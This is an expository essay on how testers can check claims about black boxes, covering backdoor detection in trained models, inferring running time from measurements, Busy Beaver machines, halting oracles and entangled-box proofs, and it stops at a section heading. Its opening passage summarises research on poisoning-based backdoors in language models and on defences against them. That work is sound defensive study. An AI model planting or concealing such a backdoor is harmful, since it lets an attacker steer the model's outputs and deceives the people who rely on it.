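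Some ways of planting a backdoor can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. For the attack to work, the training process has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the triggers too. In experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker. But the defender needs examples of triggers, and a tester who has never seen the backdoor in use may have none.

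A defender may not need to find the backdoor in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers a defender who only has to decide whether a given input triggers it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which summarises that work, describes a defence that trains several new models on the suspect model's answers and takes a majority vote. With no limit on computing time, a defender can succeed if and only if the altered fraction of inputs is small compared with 1 divided by a measure of the model's complexity. For neural networks, this measure is similar to the number of parameters, so defending a model with a billion parameters would require an altered fraction well below about one in a billion.

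A forum post, *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, shows that a weak tester can get around the limit on computing time with help from a powerful prover that may lie. The tester first collects a trusted function's answers to random inputs. For each new input, the prover must then show, through an interactive proof, that nearly all small circuits consistent with the trusted answers agree with the suspect function on that input. The post's theorem covers a single bad input placed at random, not one an attacker chose.

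A user can also avoid a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the self-correction method of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld to trained models. This method queries the model on inputs that look like ordinary random ones, so they are unlikely to trigger the backdoor. Averaging the model's answers on inputs close to the original would be less safe, because an attacker could have altered all of those answers. Self-correction needs only the model's answers, but it works only when the correct answers have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial.

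## What finite measurements show about running time

A hidden trigger can make a box slow instead of wrong. Suppose a SAT solver answers every formula correctly, and does so within seconds except for one secret formula of 1,000 symbols, which takes a century. A tester will see only short times unless they happen to try that formula. Even then, the result doesn't refute the claim that the box runs in polynomial time, because a polynomial bound with a large enough constant allows for one slow formula.

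### What one slow run refutes

A single slow run refutes a bound that the seller has stated in full, such as "never more than 1,000·n³ steps". At n = 1,000 the limit is 10¹² steps, which take about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. If the box is still running after that, the claim is false. The seller must also state how many steps the box takes per second, since the tester can measure only seconds.

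The claim that a black box runs in polynomial time means that its running time on inputs of size n is at most c·n^k for some constants c and k, but it doesn't specify those constants. A slow run rules out some pairs of c and k but leaves infinitely many larger ones, which is why Leitsch and colleagues want information about the polynomial.

Fast runs don't prove the claim either, because exponential growth can start slowly. A box that takes 1.02^n steps on inputs of size n is faster than one that takes n² steps at every size from 2 to 654, but about 40 billion times slower at n = 2,000.

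In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) traces the preference for polynomial time to a 1965 paper by Jack Edmonds, who wanted to say in what sense his method for pairing up the points of a graph was "good". Edmonds asked for a bound that holds at every size, but warned against applying any such criterion rigidly. Recht objects that n^1000 also counts as polynomial. A box that takes 2^n steps is faster than one that takes n^1000 until n is about 13,750, which is larger than any size a customer could use.

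### Testing forever doesn't help

A buyer who keeps checking a SAT box's answers forever will eventually settle on the right verdict about whether they are all correct, but will never know that the verdict is right. Even endless measurements can't guarantee that the buyer will eventually settle on the right verdict about the box's running time.

No rule can settle on the right verdict about whether a box runs in polynomial time for every possible box, even if the tester learns the box's longest time at size 1, then at size 2, and so on, and can revise the verdict after each. Suppose such a rule existed, and consider a box that takes n steps at each size n until the tester announces "polynomial". The tester must do so at some point, because a box that always took n steps would be polynomial. From the next size on, the box takes 2^n steps until the tester announces "not polynomial", which must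 happen for a similar reason. The box then goes back to n steps, and the cycle repeats. The tester therefore changes the verdict infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that the rule settles.

The tester can partly determine whether the box runs in polynomial time by proposing the bounds n, 2n², 3n³ and so on, moving to the next one whenever the box exceeds the current one. The proposals eventually stop at a bound that holds if the box runs in polynomial time, and continue forever otherwise. But the tester can't distinguish a bound that will always hold from one that the box hasn't exceeded yet.

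This argument assumes that the tester knows the longest running time at each size measured. To learn it for even one size, the tester would have to run every input of that size, which is already impossible for 3-SAT formulas with ten variables.

### Estimating growth from a few sizes

In practice, people fit curves to the measured times. Catherine McGeoch, Doina Precup and Paul Cohen compared five rules for this in *How to Find Big-Oh in Your Data Set (and How Not To)* (1997). One rule is to divide the times by a guess, such as n², and check whether the result still rises as n grows. Another is to plot the logarithm of the time against the logarithm of the size and take the slope of the best-fitting straight line as the exponent. The researchers acknowledged that no such rule can guarantee a correct answer, although some are provably right for certain families of functions.

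The slope rule can be badly wrong at small sizes. With only two measurements, at n and 2n, the slope is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the time grows. For a box that takes exactly n² steps, the slope is always 2. Here are the slopes for three boxes with less simple running times.

| Steps on an input of size n | From 100 to 200 | From 200 to 400 | From 400 to 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² + 1,000n | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.36 |
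| 1.02^n | 2.86 | 5.71 | 11.43 |
| 1,000n + 1.02^n | 1.00 | 1.01 | 4.38 |

The second box's slope doubles each time, which reveals exponential growth. A rising slope doesn't always mean exponential growth, though, since the first box's slope also rises, but only toward 2. The third box looks linear up to n = 400, where the exponential part still accounts for less than 1% of the running time, so a tester who stopped there would rank it above the first.

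A seller can produce this effect deliberately by making the box wait before answering small inputs. The box can't answer sooner than its method allows, but these delays make its running time appear to grow more slowly with input size than it does.

Researchers can fit a curve to running times at smaller input sizes and test whether it predicts the times at larger ones. Zongxu Mu and Holger Hoos did this for five SAT solvers in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition* (2015), using random formulas near the hardest ratio, 4.27 clauses per variable. For each solver, they fitted a polynomial and an exponential curve to the median times at smaller sizes. They then resampled their data to estimate how far the medians at larger sizes could differ from each curve by chance.

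Three of the solvers used local search, which starts from a random assignment and keeps changing variables that appear in false clauses. Local search can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists. On satisfiable formulas, the median running times of these three solvers grew polynomially. The other two solvers searched systematically, backtracking at contradictions, and their median running times grew exponentially on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

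The exponential result for unsatisfiable formulas fits Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem on the length of resolution proofs. I don't know of a theorem that supports the polynomial result at this ratio, so it could fail at sizes beyond those tested. The polynomial result also concerns median times, which wouldn't change if the slower half of the formulas each took a million times longer. Physicists who look for speedups in quantum machines have the same problem with fitted curves.

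### Searching for slow inputs

A tester can deliberately look for slow inputs. Klee and Minty designed slow inputs for the simplex method by hand, knowing the rule it followed. Doug McIlroy showed in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (1999) that a tester can sometimes find slow inputs without reading the program.

Quicksort picks one item from a list, the pivot, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and then sorts each side. It is fast if the pivots fall near the middle of the sorted order. Standard sorting programs call a separate routine to compare two items, and McIlroy wrote a comparison routine that makes quicksort slow. It starts with every value undecided. When the program compares two undecided items, the routine gives one of them, preferably the likely pivot, the smallest unused value. Undecided items always count as larger than those with values.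 The pivot therefore ends up near the bottom of the order, and each round removes only a few items. The running time grows like n² instead of n·log n. At the end, the tester has a complete list that will slow the same program again if it is deterministic.

A SAT box sends no queries to the tester, so the tester can use only its running times, but these can be enough to guide a search for hard instances. In *Evolving Combinatorial Problem Instances That Are Difficult to Solve* (2006), Jano van Hemert started with a collection of instances, measured how much effort a solver needed for each, and repeatedly bred new instances from the hardest. The method produced instances of SAT, the travelling salesman problem and a third problem that were harder than those in popular test collections.

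Access to the program makes the search more precise. SlowFuzz, a tool that Theofilos Petsios and colleagues published in 2017, counts the instructions a program executes, changes inputs at random, and keeps the changes that raise the count. The inputs it found include some that slow down the tables the programming language PHP uses to store data.

All these searches work by small improvements, so they can find a slow input only if the inputs near it are also somewhat slow. They wouldn't find the secret formula that takes a century, because every other formula takes seconds, even one that differs by a single symbol. A search that finds no slow input therefore doesn't establish an upper bound on the running time.

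### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A proof can settle questions about running time that timings can't, and a recent example concerns 3-SAT. Trying all assignments takes 2^n steps. According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer improved on this in 1985 with an algorithm that takes about 1.618^n, and later deterministic algorithms brought the base down to about 1.33.

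This progress has a limit if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some c > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula within 2^(cn) steps, even allowing an extra factor polynomial in the formula's length.

To refute this, it is enough to find an algorithm for each c > 0 that stays within 2^(cn). As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out, these may be different algorithms for different values of c. A simplified proof by Shiva Kintali, which Cook quotes, has this form. For every ε > 0 it gives an algorithm that takes at most

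C_ε · (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) · 2^(εn)

steps on a formula with m clauses. The numbers C_ε and c_ε depend on ε, and the statement doesn't limit how large they become as ε shrinks. At n = 1,000, reducing ε from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the last factor by 2^300, but the other two may rise by more.

An internal model at OpenAI and another at Anthropic each found a single algorithm that works for every ε. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both did so on 16 October, ten days before the announcements. Anthropic states that its model needed 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The bound in both papers is

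2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n))

for some constant C. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. OpenAI's covers a slightly slower bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, which is also enough to refute ETH. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

### How large the formulas have to be

The bound is better than 2^n only when C·log log n is less than √(log n). With base-2 logarithms, the value of n at which this happens depends enormously on C.

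| C | The bound beats 2^n beyond |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2^16 = 65,536 variables |
| 2 | 2^256 variables |
| 10 | about 2^20,500 variables |

Even with C = 1, the exponent for a million variables would fall only from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. With C = 2, a formula would need about a thousandth as many variables as there are atoms in the observable universe before it benefited.

These values of C are only examples. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) puts the crossover for Anthropic's actual algorithm at more than 10^10,000 variables. But according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), Anthropic's paper gives a lower figure, stating that its bound beats trying all assignments only beyond 2^8,000 (about 10^2,400) clauses for formulas with as many clauses as variables.

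Majdoddin's account of the algorithm shows where this number comes from. The algorithm divides the clauses into K groups. Groups that contain the same variable share bits so that they agree on its value. Each group has a table that shows which settings of its bits satisfy its clauses. The algorithm counts the satisfying assignments by multiplying the table entries for each setting of all the shared bits and adding up the products.

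Trying every setting is the method at level 0. At each higher level, the algorithm

1. arranges the groups in a square grid;
2. rewrites the sum as many simpler terms, some with a minus sign;
3. merges either the rows or the columns for each term, whichever is cheaper;
4. passes the resulting smaller problems to the level below.

With m clauses of three variables each, the main part of the algorithm's running time is at most 2^(6em) steps, where e is an exponent that falls from level to level. When there are as many variables as clauses, trying all assignments takes 2^m steps, so the algorithm's bound is lower only if e is below 1/6, or about 0.167.

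| Level | Number of groups, K | Exponent, e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^18 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2^72 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2^186 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2^420 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2^894 | 0.16 |

Level 4 is the first that is good enough. The proof requires at least K⁹ clauses, which is 2^8,046.

The numbers grow this quickly because each level divides e by at most √2 but at least squares K. Dividing e by ten therefore requires raising K to at least the hundredth power.

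Trying all assignments is also a weak baseline. Majdoddin puts the crossover with the best earlier algorithms at no less than about 2^33,858 clauses for the same kind of formula, and lowers it to about 2^420 with a series of improvements. For 3-SAT formulas in general, the crossover for Anthropic's version is at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can overtake the best earlier ones on general formulas below about 2^6,000 variables, judged by the main term of its running time.

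Most of these figures are proved bounds, and an algorithm may run faster than its proved bound, but OpenAI's cannot be expected to. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the algorithm's tests and found that the main version tries all assignments whenever there are fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A second version does so below 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

Suppose a seller had put OpenAI's algorithm in a box and correctly claimed that its running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. A tester would still have measured exponential growth at every input size that fits into any computer, so every curve-fitting rule would have rejected the claim.

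### What a fast 3-SAT box would still show

Because ETH is now known to be false, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues propose replacing it with an older conjecture in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). This is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced in 1990. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues prove it equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves all 3-SAT formulas within about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The October algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent exceeds n^0.99, or any other fixed power below n, once n is large enough.

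Many results that depended on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form under the older hypothesis. Under ETH, no algorithm could find the shortest tour through n points in the plane in time 2^(o(√n)), meaning that the exponent could not grow more slowly than √n. Under the older hypothesis, the exponent can't stay below, for example, n^0.49.

A box that solved every 3-SAT formula with n variables within 2^√n steps would refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis. For 1,000 variables, that bound is about three billion steps, or three seconds at a billion steps a second. The best earlier deterministic algorithm has a bound of about 2^409 steps at that size. Because the seller claims a specific bound, a single 1,000-variable formula that takes the box an hour would refute the claim. If the box answers every test formula in time, the tester has learned something surprising about those formulas but nothing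 about larger ones.

### Costs that a clock doesn't measure

Leitsch and colleagues' definition of a black box includes its computing time but not the amount of hardware it uses. Suppose a seller offers a SAT box over the internet and rents more processors for larger formulas. If each processor tries a billion assignments a second, about 1,100 processors can try every assignment to 40 variables in one second. For 50 variables the seller needs about 1.1 million processors, and for 60 more than a billion. The tester measures one second at every size until the seller runs out of processors.

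In 1994 Leonard Adleman used strands of DNA to find a route that visits each of seven points exactly once. Huge numbers of strands formed at the same time, each representing a possible route, and Adleman filtered out the wrong ones. The number of laboratory steps grows slowly with the number of points, but the amount of DNA grows exponentially. Juris Hartmanis calculated that for 200 points the same method would need a mass of DNA greater than the Earth's.

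The hidden resource can also be energy. According to relativity, time passes more slowly for a fast traveller, so a customer could start an ordinary computer, fly off at nearly the speed of light and return when it has finished. If the computer needs 2^100 steps, which take 40 trillion years, a one-tonne spaceship would need more energy than the Sun gives off in three months to make the wait one year for the customer, and each additional variable would double that energy.

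The precision a computation needs is easy to overlook when counting its steps. A machine that starts with 2 and squares it 100 times does only 100 multiplications, but the result has more than 10³⁰ binary digits. Arnold Schönhage showed in 1979 that a machine could solve NP-complete problems in a polynomial number of steps if it could add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any size in one step each. A physical device that represents such numbers by voltages or lengths would have to set and read them with impossible accuracy.

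Soap films are a well-known example of a physical device that seems to solve a hard problem quickly. The Steiner tree problem asks for the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points, with extra junctions allowed, and it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If somebody dips two glass plates with pegs between them in soapy water, the film that remains contracts into a short network almost at once. Scott Aaronson tried this and described the results in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). The film could settle into a network longer than the shortest one, and another dip could give a different result.

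If four pegs stand at the corners of a 10 by 12 centimetre rectangle, the shortest network connecting them is 29.3 centimetres long. It has two junctions, joined by a line parallel to the longer sides. A similar network with that line parallel to the shorter sides is 30.8 centimetres long. The forces balance at every junction in both networks, so a film that reaches the longer one stays there.

The number of such stable networks can grow exponentially with the number of pegs. Each dip is still fast, but the relevant running time includes every dip until the shortest network first appears. The tester would already have to know the shortest length to recognize that network.

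## Claims to compute what no Turing machine can

A tester can prove that a soap film has settled into the wrong network by finding a shorter one. A halting oracle is harder to test, because running a program can expose an error only when the oracle has wrongly said that the program never halts.

If the box answers "never halts" for a program that stops after a million steps, the tester can catch the error by running the program. But suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, implies that this program runs forever. If the conjecture is true, the box is wrong to answer "halts", but running the program for a century wouldn't prove the error, because the run alone couldn't rule out the program stopping later.

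A proof of the conjecture would refute the claim that the program halts, by showing that it runs forever. But no method finds such a proof for every program that runs forever. If one did, a tester could solve the halting problem by running any program while searching for a proof that it never halts, since either the program would halt or the search would find a proof.

### Asking how many steps

When a SAT box answers "satisfiable", a tester can ask it for a satisfying assignment. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar demand for halting oracles, in which the box must answer either "never halts" or a whole number N, meaning that the program stops within N steps. A tester can then refute any wrong answer by running the program for a finite number of steps, until it either stops after the box answered "never halts" or is still running after, say, 5,000 steps when the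 box answered 5,000.

Taylor extended the idea to questions with more quantifiers, such as whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. If the box answers "yes", it must be able to name such a pair above any number the tester picks. If it answers "no", it must name a number above which there are no such pairs, and the tester can search for a counterexample. If the answer is wrong, there is some number or pair the tester could choose that would show it.

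Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that nobody can receive an arbitrary whole number all at once. The tester sees a limited number of digits per second and doesn't know how many are still to come. A box could answer "halts" for a program that runs forever and then print the digits of N, last digit first, without ever finishing.

Kosoy's example is a box that follows an unusual arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, also holds in number systems with extra elements larger than every ordinary number. If these axioms are consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in them never stops, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms can't prove that it never stops. In some of the larger systems, the program therefore "stops" after a number of steps that is one of the extra elements.

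A box that answered according to such a system would never contradict anything the axioms can prove. Asking for the number of digits first wouldn't help, because the count would itself have endlessly many digits. A tester who accepts stronger axioms could refute this answer, but those axioms would still fail to refute similar wrong answers about other programs.

Taylor accepted the point and added a note that the argument assumes the box returns an ordinary whole number. She then turned to boxes that only answer yes or no.

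### Catching an ordinary program

Some claims to do what no Turing machine can are still falsifiable. Suppose the tester asks only about programs that print 0 or 1 if they stop. The box must predict the digit, and either answer counts as right if the program never stops. Taylor calls a box that always succeeds an "arbitration oracle". The tester can expose any wrong answer by running the program until it stops.

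No ordinary program P can do this for every question. Somebody can write a program N that runs P on N's own text and then prints the opposite of P's digit. If P always answers, N always stops, and P is wrong about N.

The same method exposes an ordinary program presented as a halting oracle. This time N runs P to predict whether N halts. If P outputs "never halts", N stops, and if P outputs "halts", N enters an endless loop. A tester who runs N sees which of these happens, so here the tester can detect even a false "halts". The tester doesn't know which program is in the box, but can build an N for every possible P, run them all side by side, and ask the box about each N once it has stopped or entered its loop. If the box contains an ordinary program whose answers don't depend on earlier questions, it will eventually fail.

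In *Church-Turing hypothesis*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Vorobey (1998) argued that experiments can't show that the box fails to solve the halting problem, even if the tester knows it contains some algorithm. The tester would need a way to list the programs that never halt. In principle this is wrong, since the tester needs only those programs N for which a run reveals whether they halt. In practice Vorobey has a point, because if the program in the box is 1,000 bits long, there are about 2^1000 candidates to try.

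A box that passed these tests forever could not be an ordinary program, but it might still be unable to solve the halting problem. Taylor showed that an arbitration oracle can be used to imitate any stronger oracle that Peano arithmetic can consistently describe. The imitation decides statements one at a time and never contradicts the axioms or its earlier decisions, so a tester who reasons from those axioms would never detect it.

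Kosoy also pointed out that even endless testing can't identify a halting oracle. A tester who checks a SAT box forever eventually settles on the right verdict about its answers. Suppose a testing program could do the same for halting oracles, settling on "genuine" for the true oracle and "fake" for every other box. When testing the true oracle, the program would stop changing its verdict after some number of answers, say a thousand.

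An ordinary program could store those thousand answers and compute any later one. It would simulate the test on all possible continuations and discard each one when the verdict turned to "fake". Eventually all the remaining continuations would agree on that answer. The program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can do, so no such testing program exists.

### Proofs with no limit on their length

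The tester could ask the box to prove its answers, but Leitsch and colleagues show that no computable limit on the length of these proofs can exist. Suppose there were a computable function g such that every halting program of length n had a proof that it halts, with at most g(n) symbols. A tester could then

1. compute g(n);
2. write out every string of up to g(n) symbols;
3. check whether any of them is a valid proof that the program halts.

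There are only finitely many strings to check, so the search would end. If it found no proof, we would know that the program never halts. This would solve the halting problem, so g can't exist. The same argument works for any set that some program can list but no program can decide.

If a program halts, a record of its run proves that it does, though the record may be extremely long. No computable proof system can prove every true case of a program never halting. Leitsch and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect full proofs from the box. The remaining option is their test set of problems that people have already solved.

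### Busy Beaver machines as test questions

The Busy Beaver game, introduced by Tibor Radó in 1962, supplies many such problems. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take before halting, when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether such a machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, so no program can compute S(n) for every n.

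The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth, predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer-checked proof that the fifth value is 47,176,870. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but most are duplicates or differ only in instructions they never use. The proof determines whether each of the remaining 181,385,789 halts. Thirteen needed individual proofs, including one that enters its endless loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

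The test uses 181 million machines whose halting problems have been solved, but an ordinary program can pass it by storing one 26-bit number, 47,176,870. The program runs each machine for that many steps and answers "never halts" if the machine is still running. At a billion steps a second, running all the machines would take at most 99 days.

Six-state machines make a better test because many answers are still unknown. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. A tester can record the box's answers now and compare them with proofs as they appear. However, all the undecided machines have run for 10¹³ steps without halting, so a box that always answers "never halts" might do well.

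One of them, Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down to a whole number, which gives 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails in fair coin tosses, the chance of halting is below one in 10^224,000,000, given how far people have already computed the sequence. Nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts, but everyone expects it, so a box that outputs "never halts" has only matched that expectation.

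The machines that hold the records for long runs are more useful for exposing brute force. The six-state champion halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10), a tower of three tens. No computer could run it step by step to the end, but people proved that it halts by finding rules that skip huge numbers of steps at once. A box that simulates machines for as long as it can and then answers "never halts" would be wrong about this one, though a box that finds the same rules would be right.

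These machines also show that Taylor's requirement helps little in practice. If the box gives a number of steps as large as the champion's, the tester can't run the program long enough to refute it.

Larger machines can encode famous mathematical questions.

| Number of states | The machine halts if and only if |
|---|---|
| 25 | Goldbach's conjecture is false |
| 230 | ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, are inconsistent |
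| 744 | the Riemann hypothesis is false |

In November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that there is now also a human proof. The 744-state machine therefore never halts. A box that gave this answer in October was right, but many mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the correct answer is weak evidence that the box can compute what no Turing machine can.

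If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that the 230-state machine theHigherGeometer (2026) announced in October runs forever, because that would prove ZFC's own consistency. Stronger axioms could prove it, but there would be other machines that they couldn't settle for the same reason. The bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* lists a 493-state machine whose behaviour can't be settled even after adding one such axiom, about very large infinite sets.

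### Two entangled boxes

A written proof that a program halts can be too long to read. A tester can instead check that the program halts by briefly questioning two boxes, as long as the boxes do not communicate during the test.

Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\* = RE*, illustrate the benefit of a second box with a graph in which every point has the same number of lines. The boxes claim that the points can be divided into two teams so that at least 90% of the lines join opposing teams. The tester knows that if this is false, no division does better than 60%. In each round the tester

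1. picks a random line;
2. sends each box one of the line's two endpoints, chosen at random and separately;
3. asks each box which team its point is on;
4. accepts if the answers match for the same point and differ for different points.

The boxes can pass at least 95% of rounds if the claim is true and at most 90% if it is false, and a thousand rounds make the difference clear. A single box that saw both questions could pass every round, whatever the graph.

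Ji and colleagues let the boxes share entangled particles. Entanglement can coordinate the boxes' answers better than any plan made in advance, though it doesn't let them send messages. In one game, each box receives a random bit and returns a bit. The boxes win if their answers differ when both received 1 and match otherwise. Without entanglement they can win at most 75% of the time, and with it they can win about 85%.

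Ji and colleagues proved that letting the boxes share entanglement allows a tester to verify far more, even though it could have made cheating easier. They translate any program into a game for two boxes. If the program halts, entangled boxes can win with certainty, and if it never halts, they win with probability at most 1/2. Twenty rounds reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below one in a million. The tester's work depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs.

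The construction starts with a game in which the tester runs the program for n steps, and the boxes win if the program stops. A procedure called compression turns the game for 2^n steps into one that takes the tester about as much work as the game for n steps. In the compressed game, the boxes generate their own questions by measuring their particles, and the tester checks that they did so correctly. The boxes also prove that their answers would have won the original game.

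Compressing twice covers 2^(2^n) steps, and so on. Ji and colleagues define a game that refers to its own compressed version, rather than repeating the compression forever. The program N refers to its own text in much the same way.

MIP\* is the class of problems for which a tester can verify a "yes" in this way. RE is the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every "yes", and halting is among its hardest problems. The theorem that MIP\* equals RE doesn't contradict Leitsch and colleagues' result. Their argument works by searching all short proofs, and a similar search here would cover every way the boxes could use a limited amount of entanglement. But no computable function bounds how much they need. With a single box, a search through all possible replies does end, which is why such proofs reach only PSPACE.

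The protocol certifies only the answer "halts". If it could also certify "never halts", an ordinary algorithm could solve the halting problem. Lin (2025), in *MIP^co = coRE*, proves that under a more general mathematical model of entanglement, the tester can verify "never halts" but not "halts". The usual model gives each box its own part of a shared quantum system, while the more general one uses a single system and requires only that the boxes' measurements don't interfere with each other.

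Ji and colleagues construct a game that boxes can win with certainty in the general model but at most half the time in the usual one. If the general kind of entanglement existed in nature, a tester who relied on the usual limit could accept a false claim. An experiment could in theory distinguish the models, but Lin notes that the known game has about 10²⁰ possible questions and answers, far too many to be practical.

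Success also doesn't show that the boxes are hypercomputers. If a program halts, an ordinary computer with enough time can discover this and then work out how the boxes should play. The boxes need more entanglement for programs that run longer, and for the six-state champion they would need more than could fit in the observable universe.

### Can physics justify the claim?

The limit of 1/2 holds only if quantum mechanics correctly describes what separated boxes can do. In the exchange with Vorobey, Joe Shipman proposed relying on physics for the whole claim that a device computes a non-computable function. People would first need a physical theory in which such a function affects the results of experiments. If the theory passed its tests, they could use it to show that a particular device computes the function. Shipman thought people justify their trust in ordinary computers in the same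 way.

Leitsch and colleagues trace one imaginary device of this kind to the mathematician Hermann Weyl. It takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. If the device runs a program and switches on a lamp when the program halts, a lamp that is still dark after two seconds means the program never halts.

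A tester could try programs that halt after a thousand or a billion steps and see the lamp light up each time. But these results would also fit a law under which the steps stop getting shorter at some later point. Under that law, the lamp would stay dark for some programs that halt.

Piyush Kurur (2004) raised a related problem on the same mailing list. Suppose a theory predicts that a constant of nature equals Ω, the probability that a randomly generated program halts. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to decide whether each program of up to n bits halts. One can run all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that have halted reaches the value given by those digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running at that point will never halt.

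Nobody can fully check such a prediction. Running programs gives better and better lower limits on Ω, so the tester will eventually find out if the measured constant is too small, but may never find out if it is too large. The constant is also hard to measure precisely. Shipman suggested measuring the ratio of two radioactive half-lives by counting decays, but each extra binary digit needs about four times as many atoms, so a hundred digits would take around 10⁶⁰, more than the Sun contains.

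Vorobey's main objection was that physical evidence can't prove a mathematical statement. When engineers verify a program, they prove something about an abstract algorithm, and the proof doesn't depend on the physics of the chip. Davis had distinguished two versions of Church's thesis, one about what people mean by an algorithm and the other about what physical systems can compute. Shipman treated the second as a claim about physics that experiments could refute. Vorobey replied that the second can't be understood without the first, because people need some idea of an algorithm to regard a physical process as computation.

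This shows that Shipman's argument isn't a mathematical proof, but belief in the device could still be reasonable. Anyone who trusts a calculator on numbers nobody has tried also relies on physics, because a proof about an algorithm doesn't establish that a particular chip carries it out.

Timothy Chow (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, gave a better reason to treat the cases differently. We can check a calculator's answer that 34 × 27 = 918 in a finite number of steps, but we can't check that ZFC is consistent this way. Suppose a physical theory predicts that a box solves the halting problem, and the box's answers imply that ZFC is consistent. Someone who thinks ZFC is inconsistent can reply that the experiment has refuted the theory. No further test of that answer can show whether the theory or the objector is right, unless somebody finds a contradiction in ZFC.

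Chow said he would trust a box with a good record "at some level", but would regard this as weaker than experimental evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord, arguing for the other side, saw no reason to accept that finite checks give a special kind of certainty. If the theory has succeeded wherever anyone could test it, a sceptic must suppose that it fails just where testing becomes impossible.

### A box that is merely cleverer than its tester

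That reply to the sceptic depends on knowing how the device works. If the recipients can't see inside the box, an ordinary but very capable program could have produced the same record. Vorobey imagined giving a modern computer to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy as a closed box. The computer would keep producing correct answers that Cauchy couldn't explain, even though it would not be a hypercomputer.

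Such a program could search for proofs from the ZFC axioms for a very long time and answer "never halts" if it found none. It would be wrong about some programs that halt, but only those whose run and shortest proof of halting were both too long for it to find. A tester with less computing power would probably never find one of these errors. The program N described earlier would expose the box, but the tester would need to know the box's program to write N.

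This rival explanation also weakens tests that use problems people have solved. Given enough time, a proof-searching program can settle any halting question that people can settle from the ZFC axioms, so the box's speed is the only remaining evidence. Leitsch and colleagues' suggestion that the box's answering time should not depend on the difficulty of the proofs is most useful for questions that nobody had solved when the box answered. Even then, the tester would have to judge how quickly an ordinary program could have found the proofs, and such a judgement can soon become outdated, as the Riemann hypothesis shows.

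## Quantum computers as a practical case

Quantum computers are boxes that people can already rent. Their makers claim that they are fast, not that they compute what no Turing machine can, because an ordinary computer with enough time could work out everything a quantum computer does. The state of a machine with n quantum bits, or qubits, is described by 2^n numbers, one for each string of n zeros and ones. Operations called gates change these numbers. A final measurement produces one of the strings, with a probability equal to the squared size of its number. With 53 qubits, there are about nine million billion numbers to track.

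Anyone can check a factoring answer by multiplication, but factoring numbers that ordinary computers can't factor would take much larger and more reliable quantum computers than those in the experiments below. The makers of the experimental machines therefore chose tasks that suit the hardware. Starr (2026) explains in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* that checking the results of such tasks can become prohibitively difficult for an ordinary computer.

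### Scoring random circuits

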